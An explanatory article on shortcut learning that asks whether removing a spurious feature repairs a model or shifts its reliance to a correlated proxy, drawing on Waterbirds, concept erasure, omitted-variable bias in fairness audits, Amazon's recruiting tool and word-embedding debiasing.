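# Does removing a discovered shortcut fix a model or move it to another proxy?

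## What a shortcut is and what can happen when one is removed

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but not reliably after deployment. Researchers also call it a spurious feature or cue. Models pick up shortcuts easily because ordinary training pushes them towards right answers on the training examples without constraining how they reach those answers.

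The standard example is a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. A ResNet-50 (a common image-recognition network) trained in the usual way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% of the kind of image on which it did worst.

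The bird is the core feature, the one the task's designers want the answer to depend on. The background is the shortcut. A proxy is any feature correlated with the label, or with a removed shortcut, that a model can use in its place. For example, if someone blanked out every background, a model could use a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on waterbird pictures. These roles depend on the task. If the model had to classify images by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Definitions of a shortcut also vary between research traditions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*: a feature that fails when conditions change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that small adversarial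 changes can break. Work on removing shortcuts mostly uses the first definition.

To see that failure, researchers split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives the sizes of the four Waterbirds training groups as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057. Given the 95/5 split, these are landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, in that order. The 60.0% above is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

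Which proxy a model learns depends on how easily the network can extract it, as well as how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They drew images containing a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label, then made the circle larger. A ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. So ranking the remaining cues by correlation with the label is probably a poor way to predict which one the model will use after a shortcut is removed.

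### Four ways to remove a shortcut

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to change the input. People delete a column from a table, or edit images so that the cue no longer tracks the label, for instance by swapping in random backgrounds. They usually then retrain the model on the changed data, and it can adapt to whatever information is left.

Concept erasure edits a representation, the list of numbers a network computes from an input partway through its computation, so that some class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen concept from it. *LEACE* (2023), for example, fits an erasure function once on labelled examples and then applies it to unlabelled ones. Erasure doesn't change the network that produced the representation. Only some studies refit the classifier that uses the edited representation.

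In feature ablation, a researcher sets an internal feature or component to zero, to its average, or to a value resampled from another input, while the model runs. The basic form involves no training afterwards.

Group-robust retraining leaves the cue in the data but reweights, resamples or balances the groups until the cue no longer predicts the label. The removal step is the training itself, though it may update only a small part of the model. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes one popular version, deep feature reweighting, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only its last layer on held-out data with balanced groups.

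A model with frozen weights cannot learn to rely on a new cue, although its later layers may respond differently to a changed signal. Retraining the whole model lets it shift weight to anything that still predicts the label, while retraining only the last layer limits it to features it has already learned.

### Five possible outcomes

The intended outcome is repair, in which the model stops using the shortcut and does the task as intended. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a semi-transparent watermark, which agreed with the label in 95% and 90% of training images, respectively. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with ordinary training and 98.2% when Alavi randomised both cues in the training images.

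Substitution means the model gives more weight to another proxy than before. Suppose a bank deletes gender from a loan model's training data and refits the model. If occupation correlates with gender, the new model may weight occupation more heavily, and its decisions may barely change.

Lost support looks similar to increased reliance on another shortcut. Errors rise on inputs where the removed shortcut had been cancelling the other one, even though the other's weight has not grown. When Alavi randomised only the background, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark pointed to the wrong answer. The background had pointed to the right answer on those images and, according to Alavi's additive model of the cues, had helped to outweigh the watermark. The drop alone doesn't rule out some growth in the watermark's weight.

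Residual information is information about the removed concept that someone can still recover from what remains. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Chest tubes are a treatment for that condition. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a predictor could still detect the tube from the edited representations.

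Finally, removing a shortcut can damage the core feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested an erasure method that trains a linear classifier to find a concept, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They started from a model that did not use negation, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. Wherever negation correlated with the label in the data used for removal, the method eventually reduced the model to random guessing. The negation classifier had also used features of the real task, so the method deleted those too.

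Several of these can happen at once. In Alavi's model, the background fix that lowered accuracy on watermark-only images also raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. A common rule for erasing a concept is to stop when performance on the main task starts to drop. In one setting of a synthetic text task, Kumar and colleagues found that, at that point, changing the supposedly erased concept in the input moved the model's output probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure began. The model had lost some of its core feature and also depended more on the concept.

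### Telling the outcomes apart

Researchers use four main measurements. The first two, accuracy per group and worst-group accuracy, need only labelled test data. For the third, researchers change one cue in the input, hold everything else fixed and record how much the output changes. For the fourth, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the removed concept from the model's representation. The table shows the pattern to expect when each outcome occurs alone.

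| Outcome | Accuracy per group | Worst-group accuracy | Output change when someone edits one cue | Probe for the removed concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Rises where the removed cue misled | Rises | Near zero for the removed cue, no larger for others | At or above chance |
| Substitution | Falls where the new proxy misleads | Can rise or fall | Grows for the new proxy | At or above chance |
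| Lost support | Falls where a remaining shortcut misleads | Can still rise | Stays the same for the remaining shortcut | At or above chance |
| Residual information | May not change | May not change | Zero if the model does not use the information | Above chance for at least some probes |
| Damage to the core feature | Falls most where no shortcut helps | Usually falls | Shrinks for the core feature | At or above chance |

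The table omits average accuracy because it is almost the same across the outcomes. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average by each group's share of the training data, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for about 1.2% of it. Raising accuracy on that group from 60% to 100% would raise the average by about half a percentage point. The average can also fall after a repair that works, because a shortcut that holds in 95% of cases improves accuracy on data with the same split.

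Worst-group accuracy is a much better measure, but because it is a minimum, it can rise while other groups get worse. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a car's type correlates with both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They then resampled the training data using labels for the background only. Subtracting their reported gaps from overall accuracy gives the accuracy for each group. Accuracy rose from about 29% to 57% where both cues were misleading, and from 83% to 94% where only the background was, but it fell from 86.5% to 56% where only the object was. Worst-group accuracy still nearly doubled, from about 29% to 56%.

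A smaller case of the same thing occurs with last-layer retraining. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that the method raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.86% to 92.55%, with only slight losses elsewhere. On skin-lesion images, where the shortcut is a patch, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. The paper rightly questions whether higher worst-group accuracy shows that the model has stopped using the unwanted features.

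Per-group accuracy shows the UrbanCars loss but doesn't explain it. Li and colleagues interpret the result as heavier reliance on the object, which would make it substitution. Alavi's analysis shows that the same gap can widen without the model giving the object any more weight, and both explanations have the same entry in the table's accuracy column. Distinguishing them requires the edit test, which swaps the object, keeps the car and background, and compares how far the output moves in the model before and after the fix.

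That test can also mislead. Retraining can scale up all of a model's outputs together, as happens in one version of Alavi's model, which makes every cue look more influential. It is therefore fairer to compare the effect of editing a cue with the effect of editing the core feature. The test can also miss shortcuts if it counts changed predictions instead of measuring the size of the change. Alavi trained networks on images with eight redundant shortcuts, and a test that looked for changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs, because the other seven cues outweighed whichever one the test had altered. Measuring the shift in the model's margin, meaning how strongly it favours one class over the other, detected all eight.

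For many concepts, such as the gender of a tweet's author, nobody knows how to make the edit. Kumar and colleagues offer a substitute that they call a spuriousness score:

$$\psi(f) = \left|1 - \frac{\text{Acc}^{f}(S_{\min})}{\text{Acc}^{*}(S_{\min})}\right|$$

$S_{\min}$ is the set of examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label, $\text{Acc}^{f}$ is the tested model's accuracy on them, and $\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of a clean model trained on data in which the concept never varies. A score of zero means the tested model does as well as the clean one. On the synthetic task, where both measures were possible, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the edit test. Because the score is based on accuracy, damage to the core feature can also raise it.

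A probe that scores at chance does not prove that the concept is gone. LEACE guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at the erased concept. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe fitted on the data used for the erasure must therefore score at chance, even if a nonlinear predictor could still find the concept or information about it remains within each diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for a method that trains the model against a probe. They show that the probe can be equally accurate on a representation that still contains the concept and on one that doesn't. A probe that succeeds is also ambiguous, because the model may never use the information the probe finds, or the probe may be detecting the core feature, which predicts the concept whenever the two correlate.

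### Why training data alone cannot identify the shortcut

All of these measurements require knowing which feature is the shortcut. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that it is impossible to learn this from the training data without further assumptions. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, A and B. In the pooled data, A matches the label 75% of the time and B matches it 85% of the time. Both match in 63.75% of cases, only A in 11.25%, only B in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

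Two different processes can produce these figures. In the first, A is the core feature and determines the label with 25% noise in both environments, while B matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, B is the core feature, with 15% noise in both environments, while A matches the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments gives the same dataset under either process. A learner that sees only inputs and labels will therefore choose the same features in both cases, and in at least one it will choose wrongly. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such distribution with spurious features, another process yields the same data but has different core features.

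They also tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the environments from a biased model, scored 67.2% on the test set when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% when shape was stable and 80.1% when colour was. A method that received the true environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

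Telling the shortcut from the core feature requires side information, such as environment labels or sometimes just the time or place at which each example arose. Every kind of removal depends on some input of this sort, such as an analyst's choice of which column to delete or an annotator's labels for the backgrounds. If that input is wrong about which feature is the shortcut, even a technically flawless removal takes out the core feature and leaves the shortcut in place.

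## Deleting an input variable: how a correlated variable takes its place

The oldest way to remove a shortcut is to leave the variable out of the data used to fit the model. In fairness research, where the unwanted variable is usually a protected attribute such as race or sex, this is called "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the usual reason it fails: the other columns redundantly encode the attribute. A name on a CV can reveal someone's gender, and so can a combination of features, such as a browsing history.

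Deleting the proxies as well may not help for long. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) considers banning lenders from using zip codes and employers from using attendance at a women's college. A learning algorithm would find other traits that correlate with race and sex, perhaps slightly less well, and if those were banned too, it would find others. This can happen without any intention to discriminate, because the protected attribute helps predict the outcome the algorithm is fitting.

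### The omitted-variable formula

In linear regression, it is possible to calculate exactly how much weight moves. Suppose that

$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise that is uncorrelated with both variables. Someone drops $x_1$ and refits the model on $x_2$ alone. With one predictor and plenty of data, the fitted weight is the covariance of the predictor with the outcome, divided by the predictor's variance. Substituting the equation for $y$ gives

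$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x_2, y)}{\text{Var}(x_2)} = \frac{b_1\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2) + b_2\text{Var}(x_2)}{\text{Var}(x_2)} = b_2 + b_1\frac{\text{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\text{Var}(x_2)}$$

The noise disappears because it has no covariance with $x_2$. Economists call the last term omitted-variable bias.

Suppose $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, with both variances equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The full model gives $x_2$ no weight because $x_2$ has no effect of its own. After $x_1$ is deleted, the weight on $x_2$ is 0.8. If the correlation were zero, that weight would stay at 0 and the model would lose whatever $x_1$ had contributed.

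Deleting $x_1$ removes a bit more than a third of the original disparity. In the full model, predictions rise by 1 for each unit of $x_1$. In the refitted model, predictions are $0.8x_2$, and $x_2$ rises by 0.8 on average for each unit of $x_1$, so predictions still rise by 0.64 on average.

Suppose there is a third variable, $x_3$, which also has unit variance, no effect of its own and a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are related only through $x_1$, deleting $x_1$ gives each of them a weight of about 0.49, and together they recover 78% of the variance of $x_1$. Deleting $x_2$ as well, as in Hellman's sequence of bans, raises the weight on $x_3$ to 0.8, and $x_3$ alone still recovers 64%.

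Deleting a variable can also shrink the weight on its proxy. If $b_2$ had been −0.8 in the first example, the same shift would have brought it to zero, and the refitted model would seem not to use a variable that matters. The shift happens only if the model is refitted, since a frozen model keeps its old weights.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example of this concern is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report on the project, based on five anonymous sources familiar with it. Amazon trained the tool to rate applicants from one to five stars, using CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men. The tool gave lower scores to CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges.

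Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. According to Dastin's sources, this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. By the omitted-variable formula, correlated terms can take the place of the neutralised ones. The team had built 500 models and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms. Many of these must have been more common on the CVs of one sex, and neutralising a few explicit terms would have left them in place. One source said the technology favoured verbs found more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

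This doesn't measure substitution, though, because the report contains no weights or scores from before and after the edit. It also doesn't specify whether Amazon refitted the models or only switched the terms off. The models may have favoured "executed" before the edit too. The sources described problems besides bias, saying that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

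### What recent studies have measured

Correlation alone does not show that a model uses a column as a proxy. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, also require that the correlated part of the model influence its output.

An auditor can look for proxy use by running the omitted-variable formula in reverse. The auditor fits a regression without the protected attribute, then adds the attribute and measures how much the weight on a suspected proxy changes. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this test to quotes from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry. The suspected proxy was the average insurance loss per vehicle in each area, and the protected attribute was whether at least half of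 the residents were non-white.

Adding the minority flag moved the weight on area risk by 10.2% to 22.2% for 16 of the insurers. For the other 18, the shift was below the 10% threshold that Huang and Hooker had chosen. All 34 shifts were statistically significant after Huang and Hooker corrected the usual test, which treats the two regressions as independent even though both describe the same prices. None was significant before the correction.

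The auditors fitted these regressions to the insurers' prices. Nobody retrained an insurer's own model with and without race, so the shifts show how much the apparent effect of risk overlaps with racial composition, not how much weight moved when an insurer left race out. Huang and Hooker also had only neighbourhood data and couldn't observe every approved rating factor, which might explain part of the overlap.

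In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) tested a trained model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem, using 59 summary features of the problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions by score, so the size of the scores is irrelevant. Researchers already rescale scores to a fixed range to remove some of that information.

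Rescaling, the standard fix, removed one irrelevant signal but left others that the model used heavily. On ordinary test problems, the model had an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is perfect prediction. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scores unevenly while keeping their order, which did not affect the algorithms, the model's $R^2$ fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both sets. A model using features computed from ranks instead of scores reached 0.66 on both, although it looked worse than the original model on the ordinary problems. The experiment didn't include a model trained on unscaled scores, so we can't tell whether rescaling increased reliance on the remaining signals.

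Even the direction of the effect can depend on the dataset. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, inferred a causal graph from US census data on income. The data didn't determine the direction of some causal links, including whether gender influences occupation or occupation influences gender, so they generated artificial datasets for both versions. They then deleted columns other than gender and measured the gap between the sexes in true positive rates, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. In the version where gender influences occupation, deleting working hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15. In the other version, every deletion they tried narrowed it, by up to 0.13. Deleting the sensitive attribute itself had similarly inconsistent effects.

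### Why deletion can cost accuracy, and for whom

In the omitted-variable example, the deleted variable carried information that the model needed. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deleting a shortcut can raise the error even when the shortcut adds no information. In their setting, the core features determine the label exactly, and the shortcut is a weighted sum of the core features.

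The cause is a shortage of data. When there are fewer training examples than features, many models fit the training set perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do in linear models. In their simplest example, the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

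Without the shortcut $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With the shortcut, it can put a weight of 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. But $s$ contains $\alpha z_2$, so the model effectively gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$. The true weight of $z_2$ is 2, which the model couldn't learn from the training data. Deleting the shortcut therefore makes the model worse if $\alpha$ happens to be 2, and better if $\alpha$ is −2.

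Which groups lose accuracy also depends on how the shortcut relates to the features that the training data doesn't cover. Khani and Liang add a third core feature, also with a true weight of 2, and a shortcut equal to $z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The training example again gives no information about $z_2$ or $z_3$. The model acts as if their weights were 2 and −2 with the shortcut, and both 0 without it. Deletion therefore hurts groups whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in $z_3$.

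Balancing the data so that the shortcut and the label are independent does not settle the matter. Khani and Liang prove that, for almost any list of shortcut values and labels, there are core features for which deletion raises the error and others for which it lowers it. The weight on the shortcut is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Y}{1 + S^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} S}$$

where $S$ and $Y$ hold the shortcut values and labels of the training examples, and $Z$ holds their core features. Balance constrains only $S$ and $Y$. If the examples' core features are at right angles to one another, the numerator becomes the sum of $s_i y_i / \lVert z_i \rVert^2$, so examples with faint core features count for more. A shortcut that agrees with the label on those examples gets a positive weight even if it disagrees just as often elsewhere.

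Substitution also occurs in their theory. In an example with two shortcuts, each has a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the other's weight to 1. The model's effective weight on one core feature moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2, while its effective weight on another improves from −2 to 0. For substitution to occur, the two shortcuts must overlap in the training data, as in the omitted-variable formula, but neither has to add information about the label.

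To test whether this also happens with real data, Khani and Liang trained small neural networks to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. Some networks also received a variable recording whether the person wore earrings. They used 1,000 labelled examples and averaged the results over 50 runs. The last column of the table shows the results for self-training, the remedy they propose.

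| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings variable | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Deleting the variable lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy fell for people for whom earrings had pointed to the right answer, and rose by almost 26 points for the small group with earrings but no lipstick. When the researchers instead kept the variable and set it to its most damaging value for each image, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7%, so the original network had relied on it heavily.

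They found a similar pattern in toxicity detection on Wikipedia comments, where the shortcut was a list of identity terms such as "gay". Replacing the terms with a placeholder lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since some comments are toxic only because of the group they mention.

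The evidence for substitution between shortcuts is weaker. Khani and Liang compared a lipstick model that received both hair colour and earrings with one that received only earrings. (One of their tables says necklace instead of earrings, but its figures match the earrings model.) Removing hair colour widened the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the worst earrings value from 15.4 to 16.8 points. The change is small, and the test counts wrong predictions rather than measuring weights. The wider gap could also reflect lost support, which can occur even if the shortcuts are correlated only through the label.

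In self-training, the model that uses the shortcut labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, which never receives the shortcut, then learns from these labels and the real labels. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on the lipstick task and all of it on a task with paired handwritten digits. In the linear setting, Khani and Liang prove that the second model makes the same predictions as the first.

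That guarantee is a problem if the aim is to change the model's decisions. The second model matches the first by learning to reconstruct the shortcut from the core features. Changing the recorded shortcut no longer affects its output, but each person gets the same prediction as from the first model. If the shortcut were a protected attribute, the second model would be using proxies for it by design. The experimental results were better than the theory suggests, as the group with only earrings kept nearly all of its gain.

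### When a correlated variable is legitimate evidence

Putting more weight on a correlated variable can repair a model, as when someone deletes the background from bird photographs and the model then relies more on the bird. In the omitted-variable formula, $b_2$ is the part of the new weight that $x_2$ would have even with $x_1$ in the model, and the other term is the part due to its correlation with $x_1$.

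This split resembles a legal definition from Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. As Hellman explains it, they count a trait as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected trait, which in the formula means that $b_2 = 0$. For example, membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease predicts life-insurance claims only because members tend to have the relevant genes. A zip code does not meet this definition, because it also carries information about wealth and income and would help predict loan repayment even after controlling for race.

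Hellman thinks this definition is too narrow, since many people would still call zip code a proxy for race. On other accounts, whether a variable is a proxy depends on whether past discrimination explains the correlation, or on whether the decision-maker chose the variable in order to select by race. Hellman argues that choosing between these accounts depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits. If so, measuring weights can show how much of a variable's weight comes from its correlation with the deleted variable, but not whether a particular use of it is acceptable.

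Lenders already make such judgements. Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that credit scores differ between demographic groups but that practitioners accept them as evidence. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, also used Californian income data to measure how much worse a model performs after a variable is deleted. About 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in the census category "some other race", compared with 11.7% of people overall, so Sharma's test flagged education as a proxy for that category. Removing education lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks high earners above others, from 0.896 to 0.887.

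Sharma adjusts the column instead of deleting it, using a correction calculated from the other columns. At one setting, the highest concentration of the group at any level of the adjusted variable fell from 29% to 16%, and the model kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. However, the test examines one column at a time, while the correction relies on the other columns jointly predicting group membership. A model could therefore pass the test on every column and still use group membership by combining columns.

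A more direct way to separate the two parts is to keep the protected variable while fitting. With $x_1$ in the regression, the weight on $x_2$ is $b_2$, which includes none of $x_1$'s effect. Predictions can then use the same value of $x_1$ for everyone. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method of this kind, which they say removes proxy effects and predicts more accurately than a ban on the contentious variables. In the example with $b_2 = 0$, it would give $x_2$ a weight of 0, whereas deleting $x_1$ gave it 0.8.

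The method needs data on the attribute that fairness through unawareness leaves out, and many lenders don't collect it. It also removes only the influence of measured variables, so the coefficient on $x_2$ can still pick up the effect of any correlated variable missing from the regression. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are close to duplicates, the data contain too few cases in which they differ to estimate $b_1$ and $b_2$ separately and precisely.

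## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

Information about gender in text is spread over thousands of words, so an analyst can't remove it by deleting one column, as they could with a table. Researchers have instead tried to remove it from word embeddings, the numbers that represent the words.

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from which words occur near one another in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is roughly equal to "king" minus "queen", so adding and subtracting vectors can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to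 x".

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied this arithmetic to an embedding that was trained on Google News articles and represents each word as 300 numbers. Some of the answers were stereotypes, like the one in the title.

The gender direction is, in its simplest form, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". A word's projection on it is

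$$\vec{w} \cdot (\overrightarrow{\text{he}} - \overrightarrow{\text{she}})$$

If all vectors have length 1, this is positive for words closer to "he" and negative for words closer to "she". Single pairs are noisy ("man" is also a verb), so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", and used the direction that explained most of the variation in their differences. The projections of occupation words on the she–he axis had a correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were, so the direction was a reasonable measure of gender bias.

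### Two ways to remove the direction

The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues edits a finished embedding. It starts with a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and counts all others as neutral. For each neutral word, it subtracts the part of the vector that lies along the gender direction $g$ and rescales the rest to length 1:

$$\vec{w}\,' = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

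It then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. Every neutral word, such as "babysit", is then equally close to both words in each pair.

Before the edit, most crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped, compared with 6% afterwards. The edited embeddings completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and their scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

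Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, separated gender from other information during training instead. They started from GloVe, a common method for learning embeddings, and reserved one coordinate of each vector for gender. They then added two terms to GloVe's training objective. The first pushes male and female seed words apart in the reserved coordinate, and the second penalises neutral words for any projection on the gender direction in the remaining coordinates. Users can then drop the reserved coordinate. Zhao and colleagues called the result GN-GloVe.

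### What remained after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg tested both methods without relying on the gender direction to measure success. They compared the edited Google News embedding with the original, and GN-GloVe with a standard GloVe embedding trained on the same text. They classified words as male-biased or female-biased by their original projections, and excluded words gendered by definition, except in a separate test with names.

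For the clustering test, they had an algorithm sort the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters by similarity, without giving it the bias labels. Next, they counted the male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated this count with the word's original projection. They repeated this for a list of professions. Finally, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict their original gender bias, and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% on the clustering and classifier tests.

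| Test | Google News, before | After projection | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also checked whether male and female first names were still associated with stereotyped topics: career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. All three associations were statistically significant in both debiased embeddings, though the science association was only just significant in the projected embedding (p = 0.0467). They give no figures for the original embeddings, so this test doesn't show how much debiasing weakened the associations.

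The GN-GloVe results are harder to interpret because that method removed less of the gender direction than the projection method did. In Zhao and colleagues' own measurements, GN-GloVe reduced the average projection of occupation words on "he" minus "she" by 35%, from 0.080 to 0.052, while the projection method reduced it to 0.019. Some of the gender information in GN-GloVe may therefore still lie along that direction.

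### Why the neighbours stayed in place

Gonen and Goldberg explain the results by noting that debiasing barely changes most similarities between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

This follows from the geometry. The similarity of two words of length 1 is the product of their components along $g$ plus whatever they share in the other dimensions:

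$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{v} = (\vec{w}\cdot g)(\vec{v}\cdot g) + \vec{w}_\perp\cdot\vec{v}_\perp$$

Projection removes only the part of two words' similarity that comes from their components along $g$. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that these components averaged 0.08 in size across 327 occupation words. If two words had components of that size with the same sign and a similarity of 0.5, removing the direction and rescaling would lower the similarity to about 0.497. Even with components of 0.3, it would only fall to about 0.45.

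The effect is proportionally larger for words with little else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. Before the edit, "receptionist" was among the occupations most closely associated with "softball" as opposed to "football". Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved above it. They called such links between neutral words indirect bias. Their edit partly reduced this bias, but they had no way to measure how much was left overall.

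Gonen and Goldberg's clustering result also shows that a linear rule could still recover the original gender bias of 92.5% of the words, because the algorithm they used, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary. The information lay along other directions, which the debiasing had not removed. Later methods, such as iterative projection and LEACE, use labelled examples instead of a few word pairs to choose what to remove.

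The projection on "he" minus "she" measured only part of the bias. The association between "nurse" and femininity also lay in the word's position among other stereotyped words. Before debiasing, the projection was a good guide to this wider pattern. The debiasing methods targeted the projection, so a low value afterwards mostly confirmed that the edit had worked as designed. The analogy test had the same weakness, since it searched for word pairs whose difference was parallel to "she" minus "he".

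Not all of the gender association that remains is clearly bias. The male-biased words in the clustering test included "teammates", "training_camp" and "knee_surgery", and the female-biased ones included "breastfeeding", "watercolors" and "sew". An algorithm that only separated sport from family and crafts would score well on such a list. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for good reasons. Topics are still proxies for gender that a system could use to discriminate, but removing them completely would also remove much of what the words mean.

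### Do downstream systems use what remains?

Gonen and Goldberg argue that a CV classifier trained on biased decisions could learn to favour men based on stereotyped words, even without access to explicit gender. They didn't train such a classifier, only a probe to test for gender information in the embeddings. Their study therefore shows that this information remains after the gender direction is removed, but not that a model would switch to using it.

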